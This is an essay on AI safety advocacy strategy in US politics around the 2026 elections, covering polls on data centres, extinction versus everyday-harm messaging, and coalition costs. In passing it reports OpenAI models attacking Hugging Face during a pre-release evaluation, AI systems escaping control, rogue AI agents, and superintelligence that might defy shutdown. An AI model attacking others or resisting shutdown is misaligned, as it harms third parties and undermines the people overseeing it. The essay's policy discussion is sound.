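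In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and about two-thirds expected AI to do society more harm than good. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. Yet Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, told a Newsweek event that AI came last among the reasons for people's votes, at 1%. In an NBC poll in October, 3% of respondents had ranked data centres first.

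As with earlier polls, the format explains much of the gap, since a voter who blames data centres for her electricity bill may still name prices as her top issue. Buchanan's respondents had not voted because of AI, but they put AI companies alongside health insurers and drug companies when he asked which industries Democrats should crack down on.

An exit poll also can't show whether an issue changed anyone's vote. CBS News found that most voters who opposed data centres supported Democrats, but that most Republicans opposed a new one in their area and still voted mainly for their party. A lifelong Democrat who dislikes data centres may sincerely call them a major factor in the decision, yet would have voted the same way without them.

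In the August survey, opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote for Democrats even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. The link is therefore less likely to merely reflect how many opponents are Democrats. But some people might have decided to vote against Trump's party for other reasons, then turned against data centres because Trump praised them. The researchers would need to follow the same people over time to see which came first.

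Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University, told FOX 2 Detroit that it was difficult to draw "a direct causal line" from unpopular data centres to defeated candidates. In Ohio's Senate race, for example, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him 50% to 45.1%. But Brown was also a well-known former senator, and Democrats won in much less promising places that year.

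Public First's appeal to both parties may matter more in Congress than it did in the election. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the group's defeats. That means 54 Democrats would still need six Republicans, and Trump could veto whatever they passed. But Public First has few new Republican allies. Of the five Republicans in Gage's account of its general-election races, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won.

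## Whether to lead with everyday harms or with extinction

The campaigns against data centres did well in 2026 while saying little about losing control of AI. A safety group could copy them and talk first about harms that people already meet. Trippenbach and colleagues made the fullest argument for doing so in November 2025, and it has four premises:

1. Legislators respond to issues that voters consider important.
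2. Messages about extinction don't make AI more important to voters.
3. Messages about jobs and children do.
4. The laws that voters then demand will also restrain the most advanced systems.

The first three premises are about getting attention. Without the fourth, a campaign could make AI a top issue and still get laws that do nothing about severe risks.

### Do politicians follow salience?

Trippenbach and colleagues support the first premise with research by the political scientist Jason Barabas, who found that elites and institutions mostly determine policy when the public cares little about an issue. They expect this to favour the technology companies in AI policy. They also cite a count of nearly 300 American interest groups that historians have credited with a policy change since 1945. The count shows that groups can win, but some may have done so without public attention, and it leaves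 out the groups that lost.

Recent AI politics only partly fits the premise. California and New York passed their laws on catastrophic risk in 2025, when few voters ranked AI highly as an issue. When AI suddenly became more important to voters in September 2026, Congress reacted within days. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reported that dozens of lawmakers from both parties were promoting proposals, including a new federal agency and a special session of Congress, but that there was little sign any would become law. Members disagreed about what to limit and had few working days before the midterms, and earlier working groups had produced only road maps and basic proposals.

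Attention seems to get more bills introduced faster than it gets legislators to agree on one. The new Congress will be a better test because it will have more time. If voters still care about AI in late 2027 and Congress has passed nothing, the first premise will look much weaker.

### Do warnings of extinction fail to get attention?

The second premise looked sound when Trippenbach and colleagues wrote. Extinction had come last in their message test, and the famous letters of 2023 had not led many people to search for AI regulation. After those letters, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, people began using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties, and stopped talking about the end of the world.

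Jacob Coxon's resignation is one piece of evidence against leading with everyday harms, since it drew an enormous audience with a message about death. One House Democrat responded that Congress should "act with urgency", according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026).

The other is the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out two months before their paper and states its warning bluntly in the title. It became a bestseller, and Harvard Law School's *A Conversation with Nate Soares* (2026), a notice for an event with the book's co-author, says that speakers have cited it in Congress and the House of Lords. Thezvi wrote that the book directly convinced Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, that extinction was a serious risk, and that this prepared him to react to the attack on Hugging Face and to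 Coxon.

This account of Casar's reasons comes from a blogger who shares the book's concerns. The dates give it some support. *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) shows that Casar was leading a group of 18 members on the issue by 10 August, a month before Coxon resigned. But OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack three weeks before that date, which could also explain his interest.

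In public, Casar puts the danger in more familiar terms. In WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), a radio interview, he called superintelligence an "AI superweapon" that could defy commands to turn it off. MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar* also quotes him arguing that if Sam Altman and Dario Amodei signed statements comparing AI to nuclear weapons, the country needs a federal agency like the one it created for nuclear weapons. He apparently meant the one-sentence statement of 2023, which may have done little to interest the public, but three years later he used it to argue for a bill.

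A message about extinction can therefore fail with most voters and still persuade the few people who write laws. Convincing one member of Congress may help a campaign more than moving AI slightly up voters' list of concerns, though passing a bill requires the support of many members.

Trippenbach and colleagues also give a reason to think the second premise may not last. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, affected opinion even though a full nuclear war had never happened. They explain this by saying that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many could remember bombed cities from the Second World War. If so, a frightening message works once people have something real to compare it with. The attack on Hugging Face was tiny compared with Hiroshima, but it gave people in the Engagious focus groups a real case of AI systems escaping control. The same 18 messages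 might rank differently if someone repeated the test now.

### Do jobs and children raise it?

For the third premise, there is good evidence that people are concerned but weaker evidence that the issue is salient to them. In the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey, 57% of people were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships, and 69% of parents worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI. The survey took place before the most publicised lawsuit over a teenager's suicide.

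Internet searches about AI regulation rose after newspapers reported such deaths. This is the best evidence that a story about a child can turn worry into political interest, but it has the same weakness as the evidence from September 2026. A real event caused the interest, so the rise in searches can't show what a campaign's message would have done in an ordinary week.

Trippenbach and colleagues have another explanation for AI's low rank. They think most people see AI as one of a wider set of pressures that make life less secure, rather than as a problem in itself. If that is right, a campaign about jobs could succeed without raising AI's rank. Pollsters would then struggle to distinguish it from a failed campaign unless they asked about particular laws.

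### Where the anger goes

The fourth premise matters most to a group that worries about severe risks. Trippenbach and colleagues illustrate it with suicides linked to chatbots. Legislators who want to prevent these deaths might require safety tests before release, independent audits, liability for harm and protection for whistleblowers. A regulator that had learned to enforce these rules for chatbots could later enforce them for more dangerous systems. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to how worries about air quality, wildlife and energy combined into environmental policy, though they call the comparison a heuristic and not a prediction.

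They also describe how it could fail. Legislators might stop at age restrictions, parental controls or content warnings, which would calm the public without giving anyone the ability to oversee advanced AI. The table gives examples of what different complaints could lead to.

| What people are angry about | A law or concession that would satisfy many of them | Effect on dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
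| A chatbot that harmed a child | Age checks and parental controls | None |
| The same | Compulsory tests before release | Some, if testers look for more than harm to children |
| Lost jobs | Retraining, or a public share of AI profits | None directly |
| A nearby data centre | A local ban, or a promise to pay for electricity | Little, because the company can build elsewhere |
| Any new data centre | A national moratorium | Slower growth in computing power, without any check on how companies use it |

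Giving the public a share of AI companies' profits could make safety rules less popular. The New Republic's *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* describes a bill by Sanders that would distribute the companies' wealth and give the public a role in managing them. People who received that money would have a new reason to want the companies to grow, though they might also use their role to demand more caution.

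Laws can also fail to cover tests run before a model is released. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during one such internal test. Hindustan Times' *The debate over AI has taken over Washington* reports that California's law on catastrophic risk did not apply, because the attack happened in an "evaluation phase" designed to draw out bad behaviour. If a law written by people worried about catastrophe did not cover this case, a law written to protect children from chatbots probably wouldn't either.

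Casar's example may be weaker evidence for the fourth premise than it first appears. His August letter paired the security risks of advanced models with the possible displacement of "millions of American workers". Two days before Coxon's post, Common Dreams' *'We Don't Have to Let It Happen'* (2026) reported his call for progressives to resist technology "oligarchs" and the loss of jobs to AI. But later that month he and Sanders introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal regulator has rules in place.

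But if thezvi is right about the book, Casar already believed in the larger danger and used jobs to explain why voters should care. His case is therefore not evidence for the premise, which would require examples of voters or legislators who started out worried about jobs and came to support limits on advanced AI.

The fourth premise is therefore plausible only if somebody who cares about advanced systems helps to write the bill. Trippenbach and colleagues likewise say the result depends on campaigners deliberately connecting each harm to broader rules. If states pass dozens of laws on chatbots, jobs and data centres over the next two years but hardly any cover the models that companies use internally, that would be strong evidence against leading with everyday harms.

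### Saying it plainly

ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think campaigners should start with what worries them most. Explaining ControlAI's approach in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) argues that most lawmakers and members of the public have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction, so the main task is to inform them. In Alfour's view, policy groups that worry about looking respectable are trying to solve a persuasion problem they haven't shown exists.

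In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares argues that if a campaigner seems ashamed of her belief, listeners will treat it as shameful, and if she presents the danger as obvious and serious, they are more likely to take it seriously. Eliezer Yudkowsky accepted that some people might be put off, but told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that someone "has to say what's actually happening" and then see how the world responds.

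There is also a moral argument for plain speaking, whether or not it works. A group that joins a debate about children because it fears extinction, and hides this, misleads the people it recruits. Choosing which true concern to mention first is not in itself dishonest. A reasonable test is whether the group would mind its supporters learning its main reason. The Future of Life Institute passes fairly easily, since its demand for a ban on superintelligence is public. The advertisements against Lori Trahan do worse, if Leicht describes them correctly, because viewers could not have known that the draft law they were opposing contained safety measures the sponsor might have wanted.

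Hiding the reason also carries practical risks. Critics already accuse safety groups of running a secret campaign, and a leaked strategy memo would seem to prove them right. It would also embarrass the parents and unions who had endorsed the campaign.

A less obvious risk of campaigning only on everyday harms is that a safety group can lose its allies' support during negotiations. Suppose a bill requires age checks for chatbots and also lets the government suspend dangerous models. The group cares mainly about the suspension power but has told its allies only about the age checks. If the companies offer to accept age checks in return for removing the suspension power, the allies will think they have won. To object, the group will have to explain its main concern, which it should have done at the start.

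ControlAI lists more than 100 British lawmakers on its website as supporters of its campaign on extinction risk, and partly credits thousands of messages from the public for that support. In January 2026 the House of Lords debated extinction risk and, separately, a possible international moratorium on superintelligence. Alfour attributes both debates to the campaign.

A reader who commented on Alfour's essay argued that briefings and signatures don't show that the approach works, and that better evidence would be many lawmakers making the risk of an AI takeover one of their core issues. That standard is fair, and Casar may come closer to it than most of the British signatories.

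Plain warnings can also drive away people who want strict rules for other reasons. The American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine, has long criticised large technology companies. Yet in its article *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) asked why anyone should panic when the government could use existing laws. They suspected that the companies wanted a slowdown because they were spending money too fast.

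A more serious worry is that someone who believes the warning of extinction will turn to violence. After an attack in spring 2026, Transformer reported that the suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public forum. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence. Transformer suggested that such an attack may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm too soon. One attack can't show how common such violence is, but any movement that tells people they may all die should expect a few to react badly.

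The blog Astral Codex Ten notes that cautious and blunt groups both say what they believe, and that each also thinks its own message happens to be better public relations. At least one side must be wrong about some audiences. The blunt groups would have most reason to reconsider if several hundred briefed lawmakers stayed on ControlAI's list but few of them proposed or voted for a binding limit.

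### Moving openly from one to the other

A campaign can also start with a familiar harm and then say openly that it worries about a larger one. Engagious tested scripts that follow this order, and PauseAI wants its members to present deepfakes and lost jobs as harms that will get worse as AI improves. The day before the September assembly in Washington, Casar covered the whole range of harms in one sentence online. Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) quotes the post, in which he refused to gamble "your job, your freedom, or your life" on technology that its makers admit they can't control.

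This approach still benefits from a familiar subject, and it answers the honesty objection because the audience hears the main reason before it has to decide anything. It works best when both harms have the same cause, such as a company's failure to control what it builds, because the everyday harm is then some evidence about the risk of extinction. Lost jobs are a poorer starting point, since an AI system that replaces accountants may be doing what its makers intended.

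The weak point of leading with everyday harms is the move to extinction. A parent worried about chatbots may stop listening when the speaker turns to superintelligence, or decide that the speaker used her child to get her attention. Researchers could test whether the everyday opening helps by giving one group only a warning about losing control of AI and another group a story about a chatbot followed by the same warning, then comparing how willing each group is to support limits on advanced models.

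### Working through experts

Others would avoid mass politics and have specialists help a few legislators from each party write a law that both parties can accept. Trippenbach and colleagues partly agree, citing Leicht's 2025 advice against building a popular movement narrowly about AI safety, but they still want a popular movement about AI.

The Senate hearing on rogue AI agents is good evidence for the experts, because the senators understood a technical danger without anyone explaining it in terms of jobs. According to an observer's account that thezvi reprinted, the senators he watched, from both parties, wanted new legislation and much stricter liability for developers. One asked whether AI self-improvement should be illegal. The observer was sympathetic to the cause, and he noted that this was one hearing with a small part of Congress.

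Trahan's request at the Washington assembly was similarly modest. She asked for "a long sequence of small correct decisions", starting with the bill she had drafted with the Republican Jay Obernolte. Leading the Future had not endorsed the bill but praised both of them for working across party lines.

That praise may be a good sign, since a law that the industry doesn't fight has a better chance of passing. But it may also reflect the companies' influence, which is greatest when nobody else is watching, as both Schattschneider and Barabas would expect. The New Republic reported that Obernolte met OpenAI's head of global affairs the day before the assembly. By Obernolte's account, the executive asked "how he could be helpful". If quiet bargaining produced a law that overrode the states and left out most of the safety measures, that would count heavily against relying on experts.

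### What a broad alliance costs

A campaign that chooses everyday harms, alone or as a first step, will need allies who care about those harms, and these allies can change what it asks for. Brad Carson of Public First Action told Hindustan Times that advocates who want Republican votes may have to compromise on whether a bill covers only existential risks, such as AI that helps make biological weapons, or also liability and children's use of chatbots. Dropping the last two might gain some Republican votes, but it would also remove child-safety groups' reason for joining.

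Dilution can also happen in the other direction, when a group asks for something vague to keep every ally. The speakers at the Washington assembly agreed that technology companies had too much power, but between them they wanted a wealth fund, a moratorium on data centres, a ban on superintelligence and Trahan's small steps. A legislator who supported any one of these could claim to have responded to the movement.

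An alliance can also become identified with one party even if it includes people from both. After Coxon's resignation, the Democratic leaders in both chambers called for urgent action, while the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, wanted AI laboratories to "self-police". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that the bill's sponsors wanted it to be a top priority for Democrats if they won Congress. The day before, Trump had told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". A Republican who privately likes the bill would now have to side with Sanders against a Republican president to support it.

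Safety campaigners did not cause all of this. Trump might have rejected limits whoever proposed them, and two leading progressives were always likely to present a bill as a progressive one. Republicans such as Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn still criticise AI companies, and Trump has supported "kill switches" for AI. A narrow demand that he has already accepted might keep support from both parties more easily than a ban would.

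An experiment could measure how much Republican support a bill loses by being associated with Sanders. Researchers would describe the same bill to Republican voters, telling half that Sanders wrote it and half that Hawley did. Similar support in both halves would suggest that campaigners worry too much about who introduces their bills.

### Leicht's warning about money

Leicht argued in 2026 that a large influx of money could make these problems worse. Many employees of AI companies care about safety and will become rich when their employers sell shares to the public. But Washington has only a handful of safety groups with experienced political staff and working super PACs, and most use similar tactics. If the new money goes through these few groups, Leicht expects it to raise suspicion, strengthen their opponents and perhaps make the whole subject too politically damaging for politicians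 to take up.

Leicht's main example is the nearly 300-page Trahan–Obernolte draft. It would have turned the most ambitious state rules for advanced AI into federal law, made them easier to enforce and given more money to the government's centre for AI standards. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Leicht thinks the safety benefits were real, though he admits he liked the draft and that it probably wouldn't have passed anyway.

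By his account, the leading safety groups rejected it because they chose to wait for a better deal, which they expected to get as voters came to care more about AI. They had also chosen to ally with unions, child-safety groups and populists to protect state laws, and these allies would never trade those laws for rules about advanced AI alone. Leicht calls both choices reasonable. He objects that nearly everyone made the same ones, so a politician who wanted strict safety rules but disagreed with them about preemption had nobody to turn to and could expect a hostile advertisement.

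He would like donors to fund a wider range of groups, including some that disagree with the present leaders. This would help with the party problem, since a conservative safety group could support candidates whom the existing groups can't reach. It might also weaken the accusation that a small network controls the cause, although if the same donors funded the new groups, critics could call them all one larger network.

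Defenders of the existing groups could reply that only organised groups can act in time. In 2025 barely six weeks passed between the House vote for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and the Senate vote that removed it. Groups that already had staff, supporter lists and allies in both parties could use those weeks, while a new organisation would still have been hiring. If advanced AI is only a few years away, as many of these campaigners believe, they can't wait for a varied movement to grow. Leicht grants part of this, saying that politics requires bets and that no single organisation can cover every position.

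The two views conflict mainly over where the next donation should go. There is already some evidence of a backlash. Micah Lasher won his New York primary while dismissing both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Leicht says heavy spending by the industry led some candidates to stop commenting on AI. But by autumn many candidates were running advertisements against technology companies, so any such silence was far from widespread.

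Leicht's argument would be much weaker if politicians funded by many small safety groups faced as much suspicion as those funded by a few large ones. The reply would be less convincing if the established groups kept defeating compromises while waiting for a better deal, and Congress then passed a weaker law than the one they had turned down.
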